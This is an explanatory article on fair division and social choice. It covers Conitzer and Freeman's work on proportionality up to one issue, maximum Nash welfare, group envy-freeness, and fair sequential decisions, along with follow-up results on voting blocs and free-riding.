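# Vincent Conitzer and Rupert Freeman on fairness in public decisions and allocation

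## What is a fair outcome when a group must settle several shared questions?

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who want different things. Its mathematical literature goes back to Hugo Steinhaus in the 1940s, and most of it concerns private goods, such as a painting or a car, which benefit only the person who receives them. Voting theory deals mostly with groups making a single choice that applies to everyone. Many groups fall between these cases because they have several shared choices to make, such as a family planning a year of holidays or a council with forty motions on its agenda. A person who loses on one choice can win on another, so it makes sense to ask whether the decisions as a whole treat everyone fairly.

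Vincent Conitzer and Rupert Freeman are computer scientists who worked together at Duke University. Between 2017 and 2019 they wrote three papers on fairness with various co-authors: one on settling several shared questions at once, one on dividing indivisible goods among people who also belong to groups, and one on decisions that arrive one at a time.

### The model

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) begins with the example of a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food most and dislikes Indian food, while Bob likes Indian most and dislikes Italian. If they only have to choose dinner, one of them must give way. If they are also going to a film afterwards, Bob may accept Italian food in return for picking the film.

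In the general version, there are $n$ players and $m$ issues. For each issue, the group must choose exactly one alternative from a list. Each player assigns a utility of zero or more to every alternative, and a player's utility for the whole outcome is the sum of their utilities for the chosen alternatives. Adding utilities is a restriction, because it means Bob's enjoyment of the film can't depend on what he ate. The group also knows all the issues before it decides any of them.

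An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes some player better off and none worse off. This is close to a minimal requirement, and it has little to do with fairness, because letting one player decide everything will often be Pareto optimal.

Private goods are a special case of the model. Each good is an issue with $n$ alternatives, one for giving the good to each player, and the alternative that gives it to player $i$ has value only to player $i$. For private goods, the best-known standard of fairness is envy-freeness, which means that no player prefers another player's bundle to her own. This is impossible when there is only one indivisible good and two players want it, so researchers often settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which means that any envy of another player's bundle disappears once we remove a single good from it.

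Envy makes no sense when everyone gets the same result. If Alice traded places with Bob at a shared meal, she would still eat the same food.

### What each player can claim

Proportionality does carry over. Imagine that a player could decide every issue alone, and add up the utility of her favourite alternative on each. Her proportional share is $1/n$ of that total:

$$\text{Prop}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m} u^t_{\max}(i)$$

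Here $u^t_{\max}(i)$ is the most that player $i$ can get from issue $t$. It can be impossible to give every player even her proportional share. Suppose two players disagree about a single issue, and each one's favourite outcome is worth 1 to her and 0 to the other. Both have a proportional share of 1/2, but one of them will get 0.

Conitzer and colleagues therefore weaken the standard in two ways. One is proportionality up to one issue (Prop1), the counterpart of EF1. An outcome satisfies Prop1 if, for each player, changing the decision on one issue in her favour would bring her up to her proportional share.

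The other direction starts from a procedure in which players take turns in a fixed order, each picking any open issue and deciding it as she likes. A player does worst when she goes last. Before her first turn, the other $n-1$ players may have settled the $n-1$ issues she cares about most in ways worth nothing to her, but she can still have her $n$-th best issue. By the same reasoning, she later gets at least her $2n$-th best, her $3n$-th best, and so on. The sum of these values is her round robin share. The pessimistic proportional share is weaker still: it is the total value of the $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ issues she values least.

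A player in a group of two who values four issues at 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a proportional share of 5, a round robin share of 3 + 1 = 4, and a pessimistic share of 2 + 1 = 3. If she wins only the issue worth 1, the outcome satisfies Prop1 because winning the issue worth 4 as well would bring her to 5, but her value of 1 is far below her round robin share. In general, Prop1 does not guarantee any fraction of the round robin share. A player who does receive her round robin share can always reach at least half of her proportional share if one issue is changed in her favor.

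### Three ways to choose

Taking turns guarantees each player her round robin share by construction, satisfies Prop1, and is quick to run. But each player picks her own favourite, even where a compromise would suit everybody better.

The paper gives a small example with two players and two issues. Each issue has a compromise worth 2/3 to both players and an "extreme" alternative worth 1 to one player and 0 to the other. The first issue's extreme favours player 1, and the second's favours player 2. If the players take turns deciding, they choose both extremes and each gets a total of 1. Choosing both compromises would give each player 4/3.

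The Nash welfare of an outcome is the product of all players' utilities, an idea that comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. In the example, two compromises give a product of 4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9. One extreme and one compromise give the players utilities of 5/3 and 2/3, for a product of 10/9, and two extremes give a product of 1. The maximum Nash welfare rule picks an outcome with the largest product, so here it picks the two compromises. (If every outcome leaves some player with zero utility, the rule first gives positive utility to as many players as possible and then maximises the product among them.) Doubling all of one player's utilities doubles every product, so the rule still picks the same outcome and doesn't need players' utilities to be on a common scale.

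The third candidate is leximin, which makes the worst-off player as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Conitzer and colleagues first rescale utilities so that every player's round robin share equals 1. Taking turns gives every player at least 1 on that scale, so the leximin outcome must too.

For public decisions, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Pareto optimal? | Prop1 | Round robin share |
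|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin (taking turns) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin, after rescaling | Yes | At least half | Yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | At least $1/n$ of it, tight up to a factor of order $\log n$ |

The main theorem is that maximum Nash welfare satisfies Prop1. To prove it, suppose the rule picks an outcome that fails Prop1 for some player. A counting argument shows that she must have some positive utility $u$. Rescale so that her proportional share is 1 and every other player with positive utility has exactly 1. She would get $n$ if she decided every issue alone, and she has less than 1, so she could gain more than $n-1$ in total across the issues. The other players together have at most $n-1$. So on at least one issue, her gain from getting her way is at least as large as the total utility $\delta$ that everyone else gets from that issue.

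Switch that issue. The others lose at most $\delta$ between them, and the product of their utilities suffers most if the whole loss falls on one person, which leaves it at $1-\delta$ or more. She now has at least $u+\delta$, which is still below 1, because Prop1 failed. The new product is at least

$$(1-\delta)(u+\delta) = u + \delta(1-u-\delta)$$

and this exceeds the old product, $u$. (If $\delta$ is zero, she gains and nobody loses.) So the original outcome didn't have the largest product after all.

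The weak guarantee in the table is $1/n$. In an example that shows how badly the rule can treat a player, player 1 cares equally about $n$ issues and loses all of them. On every issue but the first, one other player would lose almost everything if player 1 won. On the first issue, all the others oppose her, but each has only a small stake, roughly $(\log n)/n$. If player 1 won that issue, their combined losses would shrink the product by a factor of about $n/\log n$, so the rule lets her lose there as well. She ends up with a fraction of order $(\log n)/n$ of her round robin share. With private goods, the rule always gives a player more than half of that share.

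The rule gives a stronger guarantee if the group may use lotteries. Maximising the product of expected utilities then gives every player her full proportional share in expectation, though the outcome drawn may still give some players less.

It is NP-hard to find an outcome that is Pareto optimal and gives every player even the pessimistic share.

### How much protection is this?

Prop1 can hold even when a player gets nothing. For example, if two players disagree on two issues, each worth 1 to whoever wins it, and player 1 wins both, then player 2 gets 0. Her proportional share is 1, and switching one issue would give her that, so the outcome satisfies Prop1. With $n$ players, Prop1 guarantees nothing to a player who cares about $n$ or fewer issues. The maximum Nash welfare rule would never choose the outcome in this example, because the product of the players' utilities is 0, compared with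 1 if each player wins one issue.

Maximizing the Nash product can give voters far more than Prop1 guarantees them. Gafni and Golan (2024), in *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting*, describe a parliament of 100 in which the same 51 members support virtually every motion and the other 49 object. Majority voting gives the 51 everything. Each objector's proportional share is only one motion in a hundred. But if $k$ out of $m$ motions pass, the Nash product is $k^{51}(m-k)^{49}$, which is largest when 51% of them pass. The objectors therefore get their way on about 49% of the motions, though Prop1 guarantees very little of that. Prop1's weakness in large populations is one reason later work, such as Skowron's *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026), looks for guarantees for groups.

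Gafni and Golan object separately that the 2017 shares all assign no value to issues that other people decide, when in practice others will often decide as you would have done. In their alternative, a player divides the issues into $n$ bundles, and an adversary assigns the bundles among the players, including her. Each player then decides the issues in their bundle according to their own preferences. In one example, three players face nine yes-or-no decisions, and the third player disagrees with the first on everything but agrees with the second on three. Her proportional share is three decisions, but her new share is four because she still wins one decision in whichever bundle the second player controls. Some methods deliver this share for three or four players, but maximum Nash welfare guarantees only a fraction of order $1/n$ of it.

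A more basic objection is that Prop1 depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, show that Prop1 may be unattainable once utilities can be negative. In their example, two players divide three items, and each loses 100 whenever the other gets an item. One player must miss out on at least two items, which leaves her with −200 at best. Her highest possible total is 0, so her proportional share is also 0, and changing who gets one item raises her to −100 at best, which is still below that share.

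They instead propose the general fair share, which is a player's worst possible total plus $1/n$ of the difference between her best and worst possible totals. In the example, this is −300 + 150 = −150, so the player at −200 passes the "up to one" version of the test.

The new share is also more sensible when all utilities are positive. Suppose that on each of two issues, one of two players values her favourite alternative at 10 and the other at 9. Her proportional share is 10, which guarantees her nothing extra because even the worst outcome gives her 18. Her general fair share is 19. Nash welfare has a similar problem. Adding 9 to everything one player might receive makes her losses proportionally smaller, so the product gives her wishes less weight.

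Aziz and his co-authors satisfy the up-to-one version with a modified form of taking turns, in which each player settles the issue with the largest gap between her best and worst alternatives. In the example with the extremes and compromises, this happens to produce both compromises, because player 1 has most at stake on the issue where the extreme would leave her with 0 and so settles that one first. But the outcome isn't always Pareto optimal. If each issue has an extreme for each player as well as the compromise, the players again get 1 each.

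Some public decisions harm everyone they affect, such as where to put a landfill or whose electricity to cut during a shortage. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian, Shah and colleagues (2026) call the theory of such cases strikingly underdeveloped. When the alternatives are beneficial and lotteries are allowed, maximising Nash welfare gives the same result as a kind of market in which players have equal budgets and personal prices. When the alternatives are harmful, this equivalence fails, and outside some special cases the market equilibria can be notably unfair.

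Another approach judges fairness by how much influence each person has, rather than by shares. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl do this in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, starting from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that the resources a person uses should be measured by what others lose as a result. In their model, each issue is a position on a scale, like a tax rate. Each player has an ideal position and loses utility in proportion to the square of the outcome's distance from it. Each may push the outcome towards her ideal, as long as this reduces the rest of society's utility by no more than a fixed amount, which is the same for every player. Moving the outcome on an issue that others care about uses up more of this allowance. Since nobody can observe the true scale of another person's utility, the paper uses scales on which a little extra power is worth the same to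 everyone.

They prove that, as the population grows without limit, there is an outcome at which all the pushes cancel out and which maximizes the sum of the rescaled utilities. For a single issue, this outcome is the median of the ideal positions, which can be far from proportional. If 51% of people cluster at one end of the scale and 49% at the other, the median is in the larger cluster, and the 49% may be very unhappy with the result even though they had equal power. The theorem establishes only that such an outcome exists. It does not include a procedure for reaching it or an analysis of whether people would answer honestly.

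Markets can connect influence with Nash welfare. In *Markets for Public Decision-making*, Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018) give players artificial money to buy probability for the option they prefer on each two-option issue. If everybody faces the same price on an issue, the equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Setting a separate price for each pair of players who disagree produces an outcome that maximises Nash welfare.

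### What became of the open questions

Conitzer and colleagues didn't know whether a Pareto optimal outcome that satisfies both Prop1 and the round robin share always exists. The obvious approach of taking turns and then making improvements that hurt nobody until none are left can fail, because the improvements can break Prop1, though they never leave anyone below her round robin share.

Suppose two players disagree on ten issues. Player 1 values one issue at 6 and the other nine at 1 each, while player 2 values all ten at 1. At first player 1 wins five small issues and player 2 wins the rest, so each gets 5. Then they trade, so that player 1 wins the big issue and player 2 wins all nine small ones. Both are happier, with 6 and 9, but player 1's proportional share is 7.5. Before the trade, winning one more issue could have taken her above that share, to 11, but now it would take her only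 to 7.

Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar (2021), in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods*, found that leximin has all three properties in a related model, where a group chooses up to $k$ items from a list, as when a library buys books for its readers. For public decisions, they claim only that leximin satisfies the round robin share and Pareto optimality, and the general question appears to be open.

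There has been more progress on speed. For private goods, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017) had a procedure that found Pareto optimal allocations satisfying Prop1 in hundreds of thousands of random simulations. They couldn't prove that it always stops, but conjectured that a polynomial-time method might exist. Barman and Krishnamurthy found one in *On the Proximity of Markets with Integral Equilibria* (2018). They give the players equal artificial budgets, compute market prices as if the goods were divisible, then round so that each good goes to a single owner. The rounding keeps prices fixed and changes no player's spending by more than the price of the most expensive good.

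In *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation*, Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019) extended the result to mixtures of goods and chores and to players with unequal entitlements. Their method, which needs no prices, starts by giving each player a slice of every item in proportion to her entitlement. The players then trade slices until no trade can help anyone without hurting someone else and the pattern of sharing contains no loops. Finally, the method gives each shared item to one player, in an order that leaves no one worse off by more than one item.

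Both methods rely on items having owners, which shared decisions do not. Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar showed that for public decisions, finding the maximum Nash welfare outcome is NP-hard even when every utility is 0 or 1, a case that is easy with private goods. They also gave a fast algorithm for their library model that achieves Prop1 and the round robin share but does not guarantee Pareto optimality. None of these results provides a fast way to achieve both Prop1 and Pareto optimality for public decisions in general.

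## Can an outcome be fair to every group, and not only to each person?

A division of goods can look acceptable to each person individually and still give several of them a valid complaint as a group. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues show this in *Group Fairness for the Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (2019) with an example of five players and four goods, two of them circles and two squares. One player wants only circles, two want only squares, and two want either. Each good is worth 1 to anyone who wants it.

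Suppose each flexible player gets one circle and one square, and the other three players get nothing. This allocation satisfies EF1, which allows envy as long as removing one good from the envied bundle would end it. The circle player values only the one circle in each flexible player's bundle, and the square players value only the one square. But if the circle player and one square player took over the flexible pair's goods, the circle player could have both circles and the square player both squares, raising the value each receives from 0 to 2. EF1 doesn't account for this because it compares only one bundle with one other bundle.

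### Envy between groups

The paper gives the practical example of a manager who shares out interns, rooms and equipment. She may want no team to envy another, no office to envy another, and the women not to envy the men. Conitzer and colleagues ask for fairness between all possible groups at once.

Let $A_i$ be the bundle of player $i$ and $v_i$ her utility. Take any two groups $S$ and $T$, which may overlap. The members of $S$ give up their own goods, take everything that $T$ holds, and share it out so that player $i$ gets $B_i$. Then multiply each new utility by $|S|/|T|$, to correct for the sizes of the groups. If ten people take over the goods of five, for example, they have less each simply because there are more of them, and the factor of 2 makes up for that. Group $S$ envies $T$ if some way of sharing gives

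$$\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,v_i(B_i) \ge v_i(A_i)\quad\text{for every } i \in S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. An allocation is group fair if no group envies any group.

Several older standards are special cases of this condition. If $S$ and $T$ are single players, the condition is envy-freeness. If $S$ is one player and $T$ is everybody, it is proportionality. If $S$ can be any group and $T$ is everybody, it is the core, a standard from economics under which no group could do better with its per-head share of the whole. If $S$ and $T$ are both everybody, it is Pareto optimality.

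When goods are divisible, maximising Nash welfare achieves all of this. Indivisible goods can make it impossible, just as they can make envy-freeness impossible.

The definition never adds one person's utility to another's, but Aleksandrov and Walsh (2018), in *Group Envy Freeness and Group Pareto Efficiency in Fair Division with Indivisible Items*, give each group the average utility of its members. Averaging requires utilities to be on a common scale, since a member who doubled all her numbers would count for more. It also makes group fairness a weaker requirement than individual fairness. Aleksandrov and Walsh prove that if no individual envies another, no group envies another, because a group values another group's bundles by averaging its members' utilities for them, without reassigning each good to the member who likes it most.

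### One good per player

The natural fix is to allow a small amount of envy, as EF1 does, but disregarding one good per group is not enough. With four identical players and six identical goods, the fairest division gives two players one good each and the other two players two each. If the poorer pair received the richer pair's four goods in place of their own two, they would still have three to share after losing one, so one of them would be better off and neither would be worse off. Any standard that can always be met therefore has to disregard one good per player.

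Conitzer and colleagues define two versions. In the "before" version, each member of $T$ sets aside one good, and $S$ shares out only what is left. In the "after" version, $S$ shares out everything, and each member of $S$ then compares her scaled new bundle with her old bundle plus one good from the new one. They add the good to the old bundle because subtracting it from the new one would make the condition too strict. For example, if four players want squares and there are only three, one player must go without. If she took over all three squares, her new bundle would be worth 1 after scaling by one third, which is no more than her old bundle plus one square. If a square were subtracted first, the scaled value would be 2/3, which is more than the nothing she had, so she would have a complaint about the only sensible division.

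Both versions also require that $T$'s goods include something for every member of $S$. Otherwise a player could recruit people with no interest in the goods just to raise the scaling factor.

The opening allocation fails both tests. In the after version, the circle player and the square player would each have a bundle worth 2, whereas their old bundle plus one good is worth only 1. The two square players have no such complaint as a pair, since they would share two squares and gain only one good each.

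### Why checking pairs is enough

An allocation is locally Nash-optimal if every good goes to a player who values it and moving one good from one player to another never raises the product of those two players' utilities. This condition involves only two players at a time, but Conitzer and colleagues prove that every allocation that meets it passes both tests for groups of any size.

To see why, suppose player $j$ holds good $g$ and player $i$ might take it. Since the move would not raise their product, a little algebra gives

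$$\frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_i+g)} \le \frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)}.$$

The right side is the fraction of $j$'s utility that comes from this good. For any one owner these fractions add up to 1, so across all the goods held by group $T$ they add up to $|T|$. On the left, replace the $g$ in the denominator with $g_i^*$, the good that player $i$ likes most in her new bundle $B_i$. This can only make the fraction smaller. Adding up over all the goods then gives

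$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{v_i(B_i)}{v_i(A_i+g_i^*)} \le |T|.$$

If $S$ had a valid complaint in the after version, each of the $|S|$ terms would be at least $|T|/|S|$, and at least one would be larger. Their sum would then exceed $|T|$, which is impossible.

The proof for the "before" version is similar, with each owner setting aside her favourite good. Her choice doesn't depend on who is complaining, so removing the same goods works against every group.

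The fractions on the right can also serve as prices. The goods held by each player who has any then cost exactly 1 in total, as if all players had started with the same budget. Conitzer and colleagues show that the locally Nash-optimal allocations are exactly the equilibria of a market in which players have equal budgets and each buys the best bundle she can afford, up to one good.

### Finding such an allocation

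The proof suggests a simple local search algorithm. It starts with any allocation and repeatedly makes single transfers that either raise the product for two players or move a good away from someone who has no use for it. It stops when no such transfers are left.

In the opening example, the circle player has 0 goods and the first flexible player has 2, for a product of 0. Moving a circle from the flexible player to the circle player gives each 1, for a product of 1. Moving a square from the second flexible player to a square player does the same. Now four players have one good each and the other square player has nothing. Giving her a square would only leave somebody else with nothing, so the search stops after two transfers. With four goods and five players, somebody has to end up with nothing, though a different order of transfers could have made it the circle player.

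Suppose all values are whole numbers and no player's total exceeds $K$. Then each transfer, apart from the few that give someone her first useful good, multiplies the product of the positive utilities by more than $1 + 1/K^2$, so the search takes at most on the order of $n^2K^2\log K$ steps. This bound grows with the size of the values, but the search was much faster in practice. Conitzer and colleagues ran it on 2,754 real problems from Spliddit, a non-profit website that helps people divide things fairly, and it took 6.0 steps on average and never more than 91. The result was Pareto optimal in over 88% of cases and had the largest possible Nash welfare in over 68%.

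These problems were small, averaging 2.6 players and 5.7 goods. Local search took about 220 steps on random problems with ten players and fifty goods, which was close to the largest size the exact Nash welfare algorithm could reliably handle.

A local optimum need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose two players each hold a good they value at 1, and each values the other's good at 3. Moving either good to the other player would leave someone with nothing, so the search stops, even though a swap would triple both utilities. In simulations with five players and five goods, local search rarely found a Pareto optimal allocation, because nearly any allocation that gives each player one good is a local optimum. The group guarantee is also weak in this case, because the before version sets aside every good. With at least twice as many goods as players, at least 85% of the results were Pareto optimal for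 every combination of sizes studied.

Checking whether an existing allocation is fair is harder than producing a fair one. Conitzer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given allocation passes either test is coNP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In their proofs, the difficulty comes from the many ways of sharing out the goods, and it remains even when the envied group is obvious. Checking local Nash optimality, by contrast, takes only one comparison for each good and each possible new owner. An institution that used local search could therefore show quickly that its allocation is fair to all groups, while an allocation reached another way might be fair without anyone being able to confirm it.

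### Groups fixed in advance

In machine learning, group fairness is usually weaker than fairness to individuals. A model that decides who gets a loan has to reject some applicants, so researchers often ask only that its decisions be fair on average across categories such as race or gender. In the 2019 paper, group fairness is stronger than individual fairness, because a single person also counts as a group. Covering all groups also avoids what Michael Kearns and co-authors call fairness gerrymandering, where a system looks fair to each listed category but treats some combination of them badly.

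Conitzer and colleagues asked whether a stronger guarantee is possible when only certain groups matter. Scarlett, Teh and Zick (2023) took up this question in *For One and All*. They keep EF1 for individuals and also require that any envy between groups disappear when one good is removed from the envied group's combined bundle. Suppose all goods have equal value, and one group has a single member with one good while another has two members with two goods each. This allocation passes EF1 but fails the group test, because after losing one good the second group would still have one and a half per member, compared with the first group's one. Giving the lone member two goods and the others two and one would pass both tests.

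They show that both standards can always be met at once if members of each group have the same tastes. When tastes differ within groups, they keep EF1 but reach only a one-third approximation to an ex-ante version of the group standard. Like Aleksandrov and Walsh, they compare groups by combining members' utilities.

### Blocs of voters

When everyone gets the same result, envy makes no sense between groups or between individuals, so protecting groups of voters needs a different starting point. Suppose 100 voters face ten yes-or-no issues, and a bloc of 60 wants yes on all of them while a bloc of 40 wants no. As in the parliament split 51 to 49, under Prop1 the majority can win everything, because each voter's proportional share is only 0.1 issues. Maximising Nash welfare would instead give the majority six issues and the minority four.

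In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer and colleagues had pointed out that their standards are most interesting when there are at least as many issues as players, whereas fairness in voting usually concerns many voters and few issues. Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, start from the idea that a given fraction of the voters should be able to influence the same fraction of the decisions. They require every group $V$ to contain a voter who agrees with more than

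$$\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{|V|}{n}-1$$

of the $m$ decisions. The group doesn't have to agree on anything, which is why the formula includes a factor of one half: if the electorate splits into two equal and opposite halves, a rule that treats them alike can give nobody more than half of the issues. For the bloc of 40, the formula gives more than 1, so the bloc is sure of at least two issues.

A bloc that does agree can claim more. Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, define what a group deserves by asking what the other voters could hold against it. Let $S$ be a group of voters, and let $R$ be any set of decisions that others might propose, with at most one per issue. The group deserves $\ell$ decisions if, for every such $R$, at least one of these holds:

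- there are $\ell$ decisions that all members of $S$ support and that fit together with $R$;
- $\dfrac{|S|}{n} > \dfrac{\ell}{|R|+\ell}$, which means that $R$ asks for more than the other voters' share.

An outcome satisfies base extended justified representation (Base EJR) if every group that deserves $\ell$ decisions has at least one member who agrees with $\ell$ or more of the decisions taken.

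The bloc of 40 deserves four decisions. If $R$ contains six decisions or fewer, at least four issues are open and the bloc can decide them. If $R$ contains seven or more, the fraction on the right is at most 4/11, or about 0.36, which is below the bloc's 0.4. The bloc doesn't deserve five, because the majority could propose six decisions, and 5/11 is more than 0.4. By the same reasoning, the bloc of 60 deserves six. All members of a bloc want the same things here, so Base EJR requires exactly a six-to-four split. More generally, a group of 40% that agrees on only $p$ issues deserves 0.4$p$ decisions, rounded down.

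Masařík and colleagues prove that some outcome always satisfies Base EJR. When issues are independent, Proportional Approval Voting, a method from 1895, finds one. A voter who agrees with $t$ decisions contributes $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/t$ points, and the method picks the outcome with the most points. In the example, giving the majority a sixth issue adds 60/6 = 10 points and takes away 40/5 = 8 from the minority. A seventh would add about 8.6 and lose 10, so the method gives the majority six issues.

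Proportional Approval Voting is close to Nash welfare, since maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, and the points grow at nearly the same rate as a logarithm. The two differ in how they treat a voter who gets nothing. Suppose 91 of 100 voters agree on all ten issues, while each of the other nine has her own favourite alternative on every issue, which nobody else likes. The product is zero unless everyone gets something, so maximum Nash welfare gives one issue to each of the nine and only one to the 91, who deserve nine under Base EJR. Proportional Approval Voting gives the 91 all ten. The Nash rule therefore does not always protect groups, even though its result in the 60/40 case is even-handed.

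Finding the outcome with the most points is NP-hard, but here too a local search is enough to keep the guarantee. Skowron and Górecki also study the Method of Equal Shares. In a case like the 60/40 one, it gives each voter ten dollars and charges 100 dollars per decision, so the 60 can afford six decisions and the 40 four.

Base EJR guarantees enough decisions to only one member of a group, but this also limits how poorly the others can do on average, even when the members disagree about other issues. If we set that member aside, the rest form a group with a slightly smaller claim, and the same guarantee applies to them. By repeating this step, Masařík and colleagues show that when the issues are independent, the members of a group that deserves $\ell$ decisions agree with at least $(\ell-1)/2$ of the decisions on average.

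Most of these methods assume that a voter either supports a decision or doesn't. The 2017 model let people care more about some issues than others, and Skowron extends group guarantees to that case. A group's claim is now defined by value as well as by a number of decisions, and each decision counts at the value given by its least enthusiastic supporter in the group. Proportional Approval Voting can lose its good properties in this setting. Under Skowron's alternative, PropRank, voters earn artificial money at a steady rate and buy decisions together. A voter may hold back money if something she values more is likely to become affordable soon.

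Links between issues cause a deeper problem. In *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) give an example with two voters and two proposals, exactly one of which must pass. The voters support different proposals, and each opposes the other's. As half of the electorate, each voter seems entitled to one of the two decisions, but either outcome gives one voter both and the other neither. Base EJR can still be satisfied here, but only because neither voter is entitled to anything under its definition.

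Chingoma and colleagues instead count a group's complaint only if the group can name a permitted outcome that all its members prefer. Even then, they find cases with more than three issues in which every outcome leaves some group with a valid complaint. They get approximate guarantees when the links are simple rules, such as "if we build the pool, we must also build the car park". To do so, they use versions of the Method of Equal Shares in which the price of a decision can depend on what else it forces the group to accept.

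## Can decisions be fair over time when the next one is unknown?

So far, the group has known every issue before deciding any of them. But a council voting on a road this month may not know what it will vote on next year. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer study this situation in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (2017). In each round, every player reports how much she values each alternative, and the group chooses one. The choice can depend on everything reported so far but not on later rounds, and the alternatives may change from round to round. The aim is to maximize the Nash welfare of the whole sequence, which is the product of the players' total utilities.

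Maximising the product separately in each round doesn't achieve this. Suppose two players face the same three options every round. The first is worth 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, the second is worth 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is a compromise worth 1 to both. The products are 0, 0 and 1, so the group always takes the compromise, and after ten rounds each player has 10. If they had alternated between the first two options, each would have 15.

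### Two rules that keep a running total

The first rule, GREEDY, picks the alternative that makes the product of the players' running totals largest at the end of the current round. The proportional fair rule, which comes from computer networking, weights each player by the inverse of what she has received so far. If player $i$ has accrued $u_i$ and values alternative $a$ at $v_i(a)$, the rule picks the alternative with the largest

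$$\sum_i \frac{v_i(a)}{u_i},$$

which is the sum of the players' percentage gains.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose player 1 has accrued utility 1 and player 2 has accrued utility 3. Option A is worth 2 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, while option B is worth 3 and 1. GREEDY picks A because (1 + 2)(3 + 3) = 18 exceeds (1 + 3)(3 + 1) = 16. The proportional fair rule picks B because 3/1 + 1/3 = 10/3 exceeds 2/1 + 3/3 = 3.

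Multiplying out GREEDY's product explains the difference:

$$(u_1+v_1)(u_2+v_2) = u_1u_2 + u_1u_2\left(\frac{v_1}{u_1}+\frac{v_2}{u_2}\right) + v_1v_2.$$

The proportional fair rule maximises the middle term and leaves out the last term, $v_1v_2$, which favours options that both players like. The last term is 6 for A and 3 for B. It matters less as the totals grow, so the rules differ most in the early rounds.

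Neither formula works while some player has nothing. The product that GREEDY compares may be zero whatever the group does, and the proportional fair rule needs the inverse of zero, which doesn't exist. Freeman and colleagues solve this by crediting each such player with an infinitely small random amount. GREEDY then gives something to as many players as possible before it compares products. The proportional fair rule gives players with nothing infinitely large weights, and the ratios between those weights are random.

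In the example with the two extremes and the compromise, GREEDY starts with the compromise because it is the only option that gives both players something. The proportional fair rule never chooses the compromise, because giving 3 to the player with the larger weight always counts for more than giving 1 to each. It alternates between the players' favourites, so each has 15 after ten rounds. GREEDY also starts alternating by the third round. But with only one round, the proportional fair rule would have left one player with nothing for no good reason.

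### Four axioms

Freeman and colleagues show that four conditions single out the proportional fair rule:

- Multiplying all of one player's values by the same positive number, in every round, never changes the choice.
- When all players have accrued the same positive amount, replacing a player who values one option at 3 and another at 2 with three players who want only the first and two who want only the second changes nothing.
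- When all players have accrued the same positive amount and each wants exactly one option, with a value of 1, the option with the most supporters wins.
- The rule never picks an option if some mixture of the others would be better for the players who have nothing, and if a mixture is equally good for them, the remaining players' interests decide.

Any rule that meets all four conditions can only make choices that the proportional fair rule could also make. Freeman and colleagues prove this in the full version of the paper by turning utilities into votes. In the example with A and B, multiplying player 1's numbers by 3 gives both players an accrued utility of 3. Player 1 then values A at 6 and B at 9, while player 2 still values them at 3 and 1. Splitting the players into voters who each want only one option gives A nine votes and B ten, so B wins.

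GREEDY meets only the first and third conditions. The argument depends heavily on the splitting condition, which is also the easiest to dispute. It requires treating one person who gains 3 like three people who gain 1 each, so anyone who prefers gains to be spread across players has a reason to reject it.

### A test on computer programs

The paper tests both rules on twelve applications running on Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. In each of 497 rounds, two of the twelve could receive extra electrical power. An application's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Both rules reached about 80% of the Nash welfare of the best plan made with hindsight. Nash welfare is the product of the twelve utilities, so 80% is what would result if every application completed about 98% as many tasks as under the best plan.

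A more sophisticated algorithm did noticeably worse. Its guarantees assume that the rounds arrive in random order, but an application that benefits from a boost in one round is likely to benefit in the next. On shorter stretches of the same data, GREEDY did slightly better than the proportional fair rule, especially when there were few rounds.

These results show that simple rules can work well when needs persist from one round to the next. We can infer little from them about how the rules would do on data with sudden changes, and the paper proves no limit on how far either rule can fall short of the best plan. Because a power boost benefits only the application that receives it, the test is weak evidence about choices that many players like. The test also gave applications no opportunity to misreport their needs.

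### The reward for pretending to be unhappy

Suppose two players have each accrued a value of 1. In the next round, one option is worth 1 to both and the others are worth nothing. In the following round, they want different options, each worth 1 to the player who wants it. If both are honest, they enter the following round with 2 each, and the proportional fair rule produces a tie. But player 1 could report that the popular option is worth nothing to her. It still wins because player 2 likes it, and her recorded total stays at 1 while player 2's rises to 2. Player 1 then has twice player 2's weight and wins the following round.

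Freeman and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A player who lies in this way looks exactly like one who is really unhappy, and the researchers see no hope of a fair rule that rewards honesty in the general setting. They point out that the problem disappears if the "players" are objectives instead of people, because objectives can't misreport their preferences. For example, a university department might want its hires to contribute to research, teaching and service. After hiring several strong researchers who teach badly, it should give more weight to teaching.

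Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study the problem for voters who approve or disapprove of each option. They cover two families of rules, which include Proportional Approval Voting and leximin, and find that voters can benefit from free-riding under every rule except the one that picks the most approved option on each issue. That rule ignores past results, so voters gain nothing by appearing dissatisfied with them, but it also lets a majority win every time.

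Free-riding can backfire when issues are decided one after another. In one constructed example, the extra weight a voter gains by free-riding wins her an issue she would otherwise have lost. This changes the other voters' weights too, and she then loses two later issues that she would have won. For many of these rules, determining whether a lie will benefit a voter is NP-complete, even if she knows how everyone will vote on every future issue.

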